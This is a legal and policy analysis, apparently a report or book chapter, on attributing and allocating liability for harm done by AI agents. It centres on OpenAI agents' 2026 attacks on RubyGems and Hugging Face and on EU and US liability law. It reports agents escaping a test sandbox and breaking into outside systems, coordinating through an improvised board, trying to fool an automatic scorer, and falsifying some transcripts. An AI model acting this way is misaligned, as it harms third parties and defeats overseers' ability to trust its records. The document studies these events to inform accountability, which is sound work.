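OpenAI's agents attacked two services, RubyGems and Hugging Face, in 2026. Unlike Amazon, which knew whose agent was shopping in its store, neither service knew whose agents were attacking it, and neither had agent identifiers to check. Investigators still traced both attacks to OpenAI, one after four months and the other after nine days.

### Tracing the RubyGems attack

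RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May 2026, a security company spotted more than 120 newly uploaded malicious packages there. Within 24 hours there were tens of thousands of them, from thousands of accounts, according to Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* (2026). RubyGems stopped accepting new users while it cleaned up. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the packages collected information that UK local councils had already published. The attackers also tried to steal users' access keys, but Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, could not tell whether they had succeeded.

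On 11 September the non-profit Nightingale Collective published a report blaming OpenAI's agents. Its researchers worked from traces the attackers had left. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. OpenAI had already confirmed that its agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, and the packages resembled those agents' work. Agents in both incidents had fetched 49 of the same files and used the same web tools.

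Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki incident the most convincing evidence, and he is probably right. Anyone can type "oai" into an author field, just as any program can identify itself as Chrome. But someone framing OpenAI in May would have had to copy the habits of agents on an obscure wiki that the researchers did not expose until September. The resemblance points to OpenAI only because OpenAI had admitted that the wiki agents were its own, so this kind of comparison would not help with the first attack by an unknown operator.

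OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own and said they had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". Its statement does not establish how much harm they did.

The Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations: OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, or it found it and did not disclose it. Either way, RubyGems got no help from OpenAI's logs for four months. A court can order a company to search its logs, or to preserve them as OpenAI had to preserve ChatGPT's, but only once the victim knows which company to name.

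If OpenAI had denied everything, RubyGems might still have had enough evidence to sue. The evidence concerned this particular incident, unlike the defendant's share of the blue buses in Leggatt's puzzle. A court would probably have let the claim go ahead to disclosure, where OpenAI's logs could have settled who ran the agents.

### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but some of them reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. The technical report by OpenAI gives the dates on which the two companies worked out what had happened:

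- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, but it saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account, and got in touch about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its investigators had also come across the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.
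- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face may have been close to identifying OpenAI by itself, since it had the server's name. The name was a crude identifier, pointing to a company rather than a particular agent, but Hugging Face only needed to identify the company. That didn't require the kind of marker that Chocron and colleagues propose planting for agents to read.

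| | RubyGems | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | From 11 May 2026 | 11 to 13 July 2026 |
| Who made the connection | Outside researchers, on 11 September | The two companies, on 20 July |
| Time from attack to attribution | Four months | Nine days |
| Evidence outside OpenAI | The packages and the traces on the German wiki | Hugging Face's logs, the stolen credentials and the server's name |
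| Evidence inside OpenAI | Records of agents' activity in training and testing | Agents' transcripts and messages, security alerts and files from the outside account |

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It got its answer quickly partly because OpenAI happened to receive an alert that week and ask about the credentials.

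OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond. In late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June another alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing much the same, and the staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some of these early signals. As with Sarao's orders at the futures exchange, the records existed before anyone recognised what they showed.

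### What METR could establish

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR identified the agent that started the board and another that sent hundreds of assignments to the others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Investigators usually know less than this about who gave orders to whom in a human group.

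The records also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the models were trying to get the solutions to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

But the agents had falsified some of the evidence. Many wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make it appear that they had run a different command. METR found small falsifications like this in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an interaction log as an impartial record. Even the linked records in Hood's draft would not expose the falsified entries.

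The review also lacked a small part of the agents' communication. There was so much material that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to analyse it. The researchers also had to reconstruct message times, and they do not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

OpenAI also chose the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report mentions. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits trying not to discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers.

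METR's work can support a finding about what the agents did, but METR did not investigate whether OpenAI was careless. Its remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. A court deciding whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack would most need the records from May and June.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, for a full inquiry, METR would want to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. OpenAI has locked away the internal model that did most of the damage but has not said it deleted the model, so a court may still be able to order reruns.

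### The lawsuits

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, but on 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, thought somebody should bring a case.

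LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the California hacking law that Amazon also used against Perplexity. That law lets the owner of a hacked computer sue, but LASST does not own the computers at issue. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which breaking another law can count as an unlawful business practice.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). In it, LASST blames OpenAI for, among other things, switching off safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. LASST wants an order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It does not want damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*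 (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the dispute will mostly be about what its staff knew and whether LASST can sue. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the practice it complains about. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The Supreme Court of California accepted that kind of argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but a judge might doubt that an attack on Hugging Face forced LASST to spend anything.

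Florida's older, broader case accuses OpenAI of deceptively marketing ChatGPT as safe, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) dates from 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack and before anyone had publicly linked OpenAI to the RubyGems attack. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction, citing the attacks on RubyGems, Hugging Face and an Australian government website.

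According to National Law Review (2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. This is a much larger demand than LASST's. Florida would also have to explain how attacks during OpenAI's internal tests connect to harm that ChatGPT does to people in Florida.

California's attorney general filed a third suit on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance, a claim governments have also used against polluters. He wants an injunction, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its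 tests.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. An agent that OpenAI lost control of may not have attacked anybody, but if the numbers are right, there may be victims who do not know that OpenAI's agents entered their systems.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on Florida's motion or on the merits of the other two suits. OpenAI has admitted the intrusion and METR has counted the agents involved, but nobody has yet proved in court that OpenAI knew what the agents were doing or that it broke the law.

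### What AB 316 leaves to prove

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. The law clearly covers OpenAI, which both built and ran the agents. LASST fits the law less well because the wording refers to harm to the plaintiff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST may therefore have to argue that the agents harmed it by making it spend money on its response.

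AB 316 bars defendants from defending themselves by saying that their AI acted on its own initiative, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the AI caused the harm. In the cold store case, A could still argue that B's agent had sent the false message. If all three agents had sent wrong counts, A could argue that the counts from B and C would have cut the cooling anyway.

The statute also treats developers and users alike. If A had bought its agent from a software company, neither A nor the software company could blame the agent's autonomy, and the court would still have to decide how much of the loss each should bear.

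Hacking law adds another problem, because it depends on what somebody intended or knew. The federal statute requires intentional access without authorisation, and the California one requires a person to act knowingly. OpenAI meant to test its models' hacking skills in a closed environment, and says the attack was unintended. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit these laws (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)). He thought tort law could adapt, and encouraged Congress to make AI developers liable without proof of fault, which is called strict liability.

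METR describes agents that joined the attack even though their recorded reasoning described it as outside their task. If they had been employees, a court might have attributed their knowledge to OpenAI. It is less clear that a court can do this with software, especially if the court sees an AI agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case. The Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of "access" may help OpenAI less, because these agents ran on OpenAI's own systems and had no outside user.

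LASST's argument about wilful blindness concerns OpenAI's staff, so it doesn't depend on what software can know. The best evidence for it may be what staff saw in May and June rather than what the agents wrote during the attack.

### Two bills in Congress

In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. A developer that knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions.

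If the final text matches this description, a plaintiff could win without proving that anyone at the developer intended a break-in. OpenAI could hardly claim that it had no reason to know what its agents could do, because it was testing their capabilities. The parties would instead argue about whether its precautions were reasonable.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan presented a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

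Neither bill appears to require agent identifiers or logs. MeriTalk mentions only liability and the power of federal and state attorneys general to seek injunctions, and Wu presents the CLAIM Act as a proposal to clarify liability. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research did recommend preserving agents' recorded reasoning. The sponsors seem to be putting liability first for now, whereas Srinivasan wants traceability in place before accidents happen.

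Liability could still encourage companies to keep logs. If a developer could not reconstruct what its agents had done, a court might decide that the developer had not taken reasonable precautions. But a company might also keep fewer logs because it worried that they would prove what it had reason to know. The rules on lost evidence create the same poor incentive.

The bills would probably not help D much, because a wrong stock count is not hacking and D would still have to show whose agent caused the loss. The CLAIM Act might help if all three hauliers used the same developer's agent, because D could then try to sue the developer without knowing which haulier's copy sent the false message.

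### Hundreds of agents and one principal

OpenAI was the principal of all 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could not reduce its liability by blaming one agent instead of another, and Hugging Face never needed to identify them individually. METR's work on who coordinated the attack might help a court understand what OpenAI could have prevented, but it would not change who has to pay.

OpenAI had given many of the agents the same login for an internal server, and it removed those credentials from new tests only in early July. In the cold store, a shared login leaves D unable to say whom to sue, but here every agent using the login belonged to OpenAI.

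If three AI companies had been running tests on one shared server and their agents had found the same message board, the server's name would have led Hugging Face only to the server's operator. The kind of evidence that exposed the RubyGems agents would also have been less reliable. Agents on the board shared tools and copied each other's techniques, so agents from different companies might soon have worked in much the same way.

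METR could follow an assignment from one agent to another because OpenAI held all the transcripts and agreed to share them. If the agents belonged to three different companies, each company would hold only its own agents' transcripts and would have a reason to blame the other two. A court could order all three to disclose their records, but the court would then have to combine them, and some might be missing or falsified.

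The court also could not treat the agents' teamwork as a conspiracy between the companies, because the companies would not have agreed on anything. If agents from all three had contributed to the damage, the court could follow the pollution cases and hold each company liable for the whole loss. If only one company's agents had broken in, Hugging Face would have D's problem, and a reliable label linking each action to a company could decide the case.

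## European law that sets proof rules before logging duties

The European Union's new rules on proving harm from software start about a year before the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires anyone to keep logs. The rules on proof are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. The AI Act's logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

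The EU originally planned for logging to come first. Stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start logging on 2 August 2026, four months before the Directive's rules on proof. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed that date, according to National Law Review. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay gives time to finish technical standards and guidance and to set up national authorities. The EU let the rules on proof go ahead without anyone having to argue that victims could manage without logs.

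The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*), which contain all three provisions on logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26 sets the same minimum for businesses that use these systems, according to BAUER GROUP's compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*.

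Six months of logs is short for a lawsuit, since the Directive gives a victim three years to sue. The logs also serve other purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists as spotting risks, following a product after its sale and monitoring how it runs. None of these clearly requires a record of which outside agent sent a message. Software that books lorry collections probably isn't high-risk, so A, B and C might never have to keep these logs. The cold store's control system might count as machinery, but the EU has taken machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The Commission must write similar requirements into the machinery rules instead, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains.

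The Directive may also not take effect everywhere on time, because each member state must pass its own law to implement it by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only three states that had passed their laws (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Others may have finished since, but Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a state is late, a victim there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

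### A burst pipe and an agent without logs

D cannot use the Directive because D is a company. Suppose instead that Eva, a homeowner in Croatia, buys an agent to run her heating. She buys it from company X in early 2027, soon after X launches it. The agent keeps no logs. While she is away in February, the heating goes off in a hard frost, a pipe bursts, and the flood does €20,000 of damage to her house. The boiler recorded a command to switch off at 2 am, but not where the command came from.

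Software counts as a product under the Directive even if it runs in the cloud, and X counts as the manufacturer if it developed the agent or put its own name on the agent. Eva has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that X was careless. The agent is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

Eva first asks for evidence. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order X to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. X might have to hand over test results, customer complaints and its update history. The court can also make X compile this material into documents that Eva can understand, but it can't make X produce a record of that night if none exists.

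What happens next depends on why there is no log:

| Situation | Effect under Article 10 |
|---|---|
| X has a log but does not disclose it | The court presumes that the agent was defective |
| The agent could not keep a log, although the law required it to | The court presumes that the agent was defective |
| The agent kept no log, and no law required one | No presumption for that reason alone |

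The second row comes from a recital, one of the explanatory statements at the front of the Directive. The recital gives missing logging equipment as an example of breaking a mandatory safety rule. The AI Act's logging duties have been postponed, and until they begin, victims cannot use a breach of them to trigger this presumption. A high-risk agent with no logs will therefore usually fall into the third row, and Eva's heating agent probably does too. X is then in a better position than a company that kept a log and hid it, much as under the US rules on lost records.

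Eva has two other ways to get help with proof. First, if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, the court presumes a defect. One example in the recitals is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Switching off the heating in a frozen, empty house looks like an obvious malfunction, but X could reply that the command might have come from Eva's phone or a fault in the boiler.

The other is for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. If Eva still faces that difficulty after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage, and the court then presumes the rest. She does not have to explain how the agent works internally. X might argue that a missing record, not complexity, causes her difficulty. Lord Rodger drew a similar distinction in the asbestos cases,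 but the Directive's wording is looser, because complexity is only the main example it gives. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals set a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, and courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows that.

X can rebut each of these presumptions, most obviously with a log. Without one, X would need other evidence that its agent did not send the command. X could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. States may exclude this defence, as Finland does, while Germany is keeping it for most products.

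### When other agents are involved

Suppose the electricity supplier's agent had asked Eva's agent to use less power that night, and Eva's agent had obeyed without checking the temperature. That would strongly suggest that Eva's agent was defective, because courts must consider how other products are likely to affect it. Under Article 13, X could not reduce what it owes Eva by blaming the supplier. If the supplier's software was also defective and its maker was liable too, Eva could collect the whole €20,000 from either X or that maker. The Directive therefore treats unknown shares of responsibility much as the Texas court did in the polluted lake case.

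It also partly answers Srinivasan's question about whether company X assembles a product when its lead agent calls agents from Y and Z. X is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the connection, but making a connection technically possible does not count as consent. The case is easy if X built its agent to call Y's agent every time, and harder if the agent searches the internet for helpers. X never approved the particular helper, but its own software chose it, so X did more than make the connection possible.

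A court may still not know whose agent acted. If Eva had given a second agent, from company Y, the same access to the boiler, the command could have come from either agent. A court would have to decide whether a 50% chance makes X a "likely" cause, and the Directive does not define "likely". The presumption connects a product's defect to the damage, and it is unclear whether a court could use it to decide whose product acted. Joint liability would not help, because it applies only to companies that are each already liable.

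### Who cannot use the Directive

Most of the AI agent cases in the news would fall outside the Directive. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company. It also excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, so D's fish would not qualify even if a self-employed trader owned them. Purely financial losses are not covered either, which rules out tenants who paid too much because of pricing software. For the same reason, the Directive would not help JPMorgan's customers, who must bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

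The Directive also covers makers and sellers, not users. If A bought its agent from a software company, A is not liable under the Directive, however badly it supervised the agent. If A built the agent for itself, it counts as a manufacturer. The Directive excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software.

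Courts will have to apply two sets of rules for about ten years because the 1985 directive still covers products that were already on the market, as Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out. AI agents may move to the new rules sooner than most products, because the law treats an agent as a new product once an update or its own learning substantially changes it.

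A victim must also name at least one defendant, and the Directive makes this easier. If Eva cannot identify a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the shop that sold her the agent. The shop becomes liable if it does not name such a company, or its own supplier, within a month. The three-year period for suing starts only once she knows, or should know, who is liable, whereas in *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* it started before the woman knew which company to sue. A ten-year limit also applies in most cases. But the shop can help only if Eva knows which product did the damage, and someone harmed by a stranger's agent online would not know which shop to ask.

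### A 2019 plan that joined logs to liability

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report for the European Commission by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, recommended that producers build logging into technology when logs are typically essential for finding out what went wrong and the benefits justify the cost and the intrusion. Under this recommendation, self-driving cars should keep logs because accidents are common and serious and the equipment adds little to the price of a car, but a talking doll should not, because it would have to record children's conversations.

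If a log is missing or a company withholds it, the court would presume the facts that the log should have helped to prove. In the report's example, A's and B's self-driving cars negotiate over who enters a lane first and then crash. B is hurt, and A refuses to disclose her car's data. The court presumes that A's car told B's car to go first and then went first itself. If A's car had never recorded the exchange, A would still have to pay, but she could recover the money from the manufacturer.

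The experts' rule goes much further than the Directive, under which withholding a log leads only to a presumption of defect. It could also settle what an agent did, which D needs to know. But the results could be strange. If none of the three hauliers' agents had kept a required log, a court might presume that each had sent the same false message, even though it knew that only one had. That presumption would be a true legal fiction, but any haulier with a log could avoid it.

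The experts also addressed harm caused by one part of a larger system when nobody can tell which part. If several companies cooperate in providing a "commercial and technological unit" and the victim shows that at least one part caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, every company that might be responsible would be jointly and severally liable. A court would consider whether the companies marketed the parts together, how much the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific the combination is.

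In the report's example, a burglary goes unnoticed because a smart home system fails to call the police. Different companies supply the alarm, the smart home equipment and the software platform, and they have contracts covering how their products work together and are marketed. If nobody can tell which of the three products failed, the homeowner can sue all three companies. A lost internet connection could also have caused the failure, but the internet provider is not part of the unit because the system would work with any provider.

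The experts had good reasons for this rule. A victim should not lose out because several companies supplied a system that one company could have supplied alone. Without the rule, companies might split up their products to make responsibility harder to trace. The companies are also well placed to agree in advance on how to share the cost of accidents.

The rule fits the hauliers badly. Their agents relied on each other's counts, but nobody sold them as a package, and any other haulier's agent could have joined the channel. The experts also had in mind companies that provide parts of a system, while A, B and C were using agents. If the cold store had made all three sign a common operating agreement, D could argue that they were cooperating by contract, though this would stretch the rule.

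Agents that meet by chance fit even less well. Suppose one person's shopping agent finds a stranger's agent online, they exchange a few messages, and one of them deletes a third person's family photos. The two owners have no contract, and each agent is replaceable, like the internet provider, because either could just as easily have met many others. The owners have not split up a product to hide responsibility, and they could not have agreed in advance to share losses because they had never heard of each other.

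A court could drop the other factors and treat technical interdependence as enough. Anyone who let an agent talk to other agents online might then have to pay for everything a stranger's agent did, which seems far too harsh. The rule would work better against a platform that advertises its agents as a team, because the platform and the agents' vendors have contracts with each other and profit from the combination.

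When the parties meet by chance, the experts mention an alternative from the Principles of European Tort Law, a model code by legal scholars. Under this rule, each party that may have caused the damage pays in proportion to the probability that it did. The parties need no contract with each other, but the victim faces the usual drawbacks of several liability.

The Directive has no rule for commercial and technological units. Its rule on components covers some of the same cases, because a manufacturer that approved all the parts of its system is liable whichever part was defective. That rule doesn't apply to companies that never approved each other's products.

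### The directive that the Commission withdrew

A second directive could have helped D more. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Commission proposed it in September 2022 alongside the new product rules. It covered fault-based claims under national law, so it could have applied to a company that used an AI system carelessly as well as to the system's maker. Businesses could have claimed too. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. They would also have presumed a causal link under certain conditions.

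The presumption covered the link between the defendant's fault and what its AI system did. The claimant still had to prove that the system's output caused the damage. D could have used the presumption to connect A's poor supervision to a wrong count from A's agent, but not to prove that A's agent had sent the false message. Victims who cannot identify the agent responsible therefore lost less from the withdrawal than its critics' language suggests.

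The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and made it official that October. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that some members of the European Parliament and member states had resisted it. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

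Supporters of the withdrawal thought the proposal added little. Parliament's internal market committee called it "premature and unnecessary". Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* argues that ordinary civil law and the Product Liability Directive should be enough. This is reasonable for somebody like Eva, but much less so for people whose losses the Directive excludes. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* mentions job applicants whom an AI system discriminates against. They cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive for discrimination alone, so they must rely on national law and whatever help with proof it offers.

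The law firm Wiggin reports that Axel Voss, the centre-right MEP in charge of the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech". He had a point about legal uncertainty, because the same fault in using an AI agent can still lead to a different result in each of the 27 member states.

The attacks by OpenAI's agents revived the dispute. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026, in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone holds the manufacturer liable. The Product Liability Directive already imposes roughly that kind of liability when AI injures someone. She also called for the law to cover the testing and development of AI. This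 demand is stronger, because the Directive generally applies only once a product is on the market or in use, and OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. But the Act does not set out when a victim can claim damages, and Kokalari herself led Parliament's work on the law that postponed the Act's logging duties.

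Italy has set its own proof rules without waiting for the EU. Its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, lets courts order disclosure of system logs in any civil claim for damage caused by the use of AI (Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*). If a party refuses without good reason to hand over documentation that the AI Act requires, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. The decree also presumes causation if the damage results from a breach of the AI Act, but this presumption cannot apply to breaches of the logging duties until those duties take effect.

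An Italian court could apply the decree to D's claim, although the Directive does not cover D. It could order both the three hauliers and the operator of the shared channel to disclose their records. D would first have to show that an AI system's output plausibly caused its loss. The operator might still refuse, because the penalty for a non-party that ignores such an order is at most €10,000.

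## One accident decided under each rule

Suppose D gets its disclosure orders but they produce no usable log. A court still has to decide who bears the $900,000 loss, and the outcome depends on which of the earlier rules it applies.

### Three wrong counts

In this version, all three hauliers' agents sent wrong counts, so only each haulier's share is unknown. The table assumes that the lawsuit costs nothing and that companies liable for the same loss end up splitting it equally. It also assumes that A's agent sent 60% of the messages on the channel, B's 30% and C's 10%.

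| Rule | D recovers if all three can pay | D recovers if C is insolvent |
|---|---|---|
| D must prove each company's share | Nothing | Nothing |
| Joint and several liability | $900,000 ($300,000 from each in the end) | $900,000 ($450,000 each from A and B) |
| Several liability in equal shares | $900,000 ($300,000 from each) | $600,000 |
| Several liability by message volume | $900,000 (A $540,000, B $270,000, C $90,000) | $810,000 |
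| Presumption that any company without a log caused the whole loss | $900,000 ($300,000 from each in the end) | $900,000 ($450,000 each from A and B) |
| Industry fund | $900,000, from levies | $900,000, from levies |

The first row is the old American pollution rule. D recovers in full under every alternative as long as the hauliers are solvent, so the main difference is who bears C's share if C cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) argues for joint and several liability when careless deployers or users of generative AI cause an indivisible harm. It notes that Nevada and Oregon generally make careless defendants pay only their own shares, but keep joint and several liability for some environmental harms.

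Compulsory insurance would make the choice matter less. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before certification. Yao also suggests compulsory insurance or no-fault funds for when the liable party cannot pay.

Message volume is a weak proxy, and charging by the message would encourage hauliers to send fewer messages without making the messages more accurate. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, would divide liability within a close network of people and algorithms by how much each participant profits from the network and controls it. If the court looked only at profit, and A made 20% of the profit from using the channel, A would owe $180,000 instead of $540,000.

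Now suppose that C is solvent but nobody knows who ran the third agent. Arbel and colleagues warn that a principal may be abroad, dead, unable to pay or hard to find, and the effect on D is much the same in each case. D recovers the amounts in the right-hand column, provided the court knows that there were three agents. If there might have been three or thirty, the court cannot work out equal shares. A fund could pay only if its rules let D claim without naming a defendant.

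### One false message

If a single false message from the shared login emptied the record, the identity is missing, and the same rules give different results.

| Rule | D recovers | Amount that comes from the two innocent hauliers |
|---|---|---|
| D must prove who sent the message | Nothing | Nothing |
| Joint and several liability | Nothing | Nothing |
| Several liability in equal shares | $900,000 | $600,000 |
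| Several liability by message volume | $900,000 | $360,000 if A's agent sent it, $630,000 if B's did, $810,000 if C's did |
| Presumption against companies without a log | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| Industry fund | $900,000 | Only their levies |

Joint and several liability no longer helps, because D cannot first show that any of the hauliers is liable. Dividing the loss among the suspects, equally or by message volume, gets D paid but does not identify the sender. The presumption does not identify the sender this time either, but a haulier could defeat it with a log. That gives hauliers a reason to keep logs, so the next accident may leave better evidence.

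An unknown owner causes more trouble here than in the other version. If D can name only A and B, there is a one-in-three chance that neither of their agents sent the message. D would recover $600,000 under equal shares and $900,000 under the presumption, and in a third of such cases all the money would come from innocent companies. If A and B had logs that cleared them, D would know that the third agent was responsible but would still have nobody to sue. D would then need a fund or an identifier that leads to the owner.

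### Whether a haulier would keep a log

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a single false message causes a $900,000 loss, the three agents are equally likely to have sent it, and keeping a log costs a haulier $5,000 a year. Assume also that a log always shows whether its owner's agent sent the message, that D always sues and can obtain the log, and that logging does not prevent accidents.

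If D must prove everything, a haulier without a log expects to pay nothing. A haulier with a log pays for the log and for any accident that the log proves its agent caused:

$5,000 + (2% × 1/3 × $900,000) = $11,000 a year.

Cheaper logging software would not solve this, since even a free log would cost the haulier $6,000 a year in liability.

Now suppose the court presumes that a haulier without a log caused the whole loss. Going without a log then costs 2% of $900,000, or $18,000 a year, while logging still costs $11,000. A haulier that wants to minimise its costs would start logging.

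Going without a log becomes cheaper if accidents are rare enough. At a yearly accident chance of 0.5%, it costs $4,500, while logging costs $6,500. The two options cost the same at about 0.83%, or one accident every 120 years.

The $18,000 also depends on the harsh assumption that the haulier pays the whole loss and recovers nothing from the other two. If none of the three has a log and they split the bill equally, each expects to pay only $6,000 a year. A haulier that started logging would pay $900,000 after a third of the accidents instead of $300,000 after every one. That also averages $6,000 a year, so the $5,000 it spent on the log would save it nothing. A presumption combined with equal contributions would therefore compensate D but give the hauliers no reason to keep records.

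A legislature could fix this by denying contribution to companies without logs, as US law does to members of a price-fixing conspiracy. Suppose D then always sues the richest haulier without a log, where A is richer than B and B is richer than C. A would keep a log, for the reason above. Without a log, B would then bear the whole loss whenever A's log cleared A. B's yearly cost would be $12,000 without a log and $11,000 with one, so B would keep one too. C would not, because with good logs from A and B, it would pay only when its own agent had sent the message. In that case, D could still identify C by elimination.

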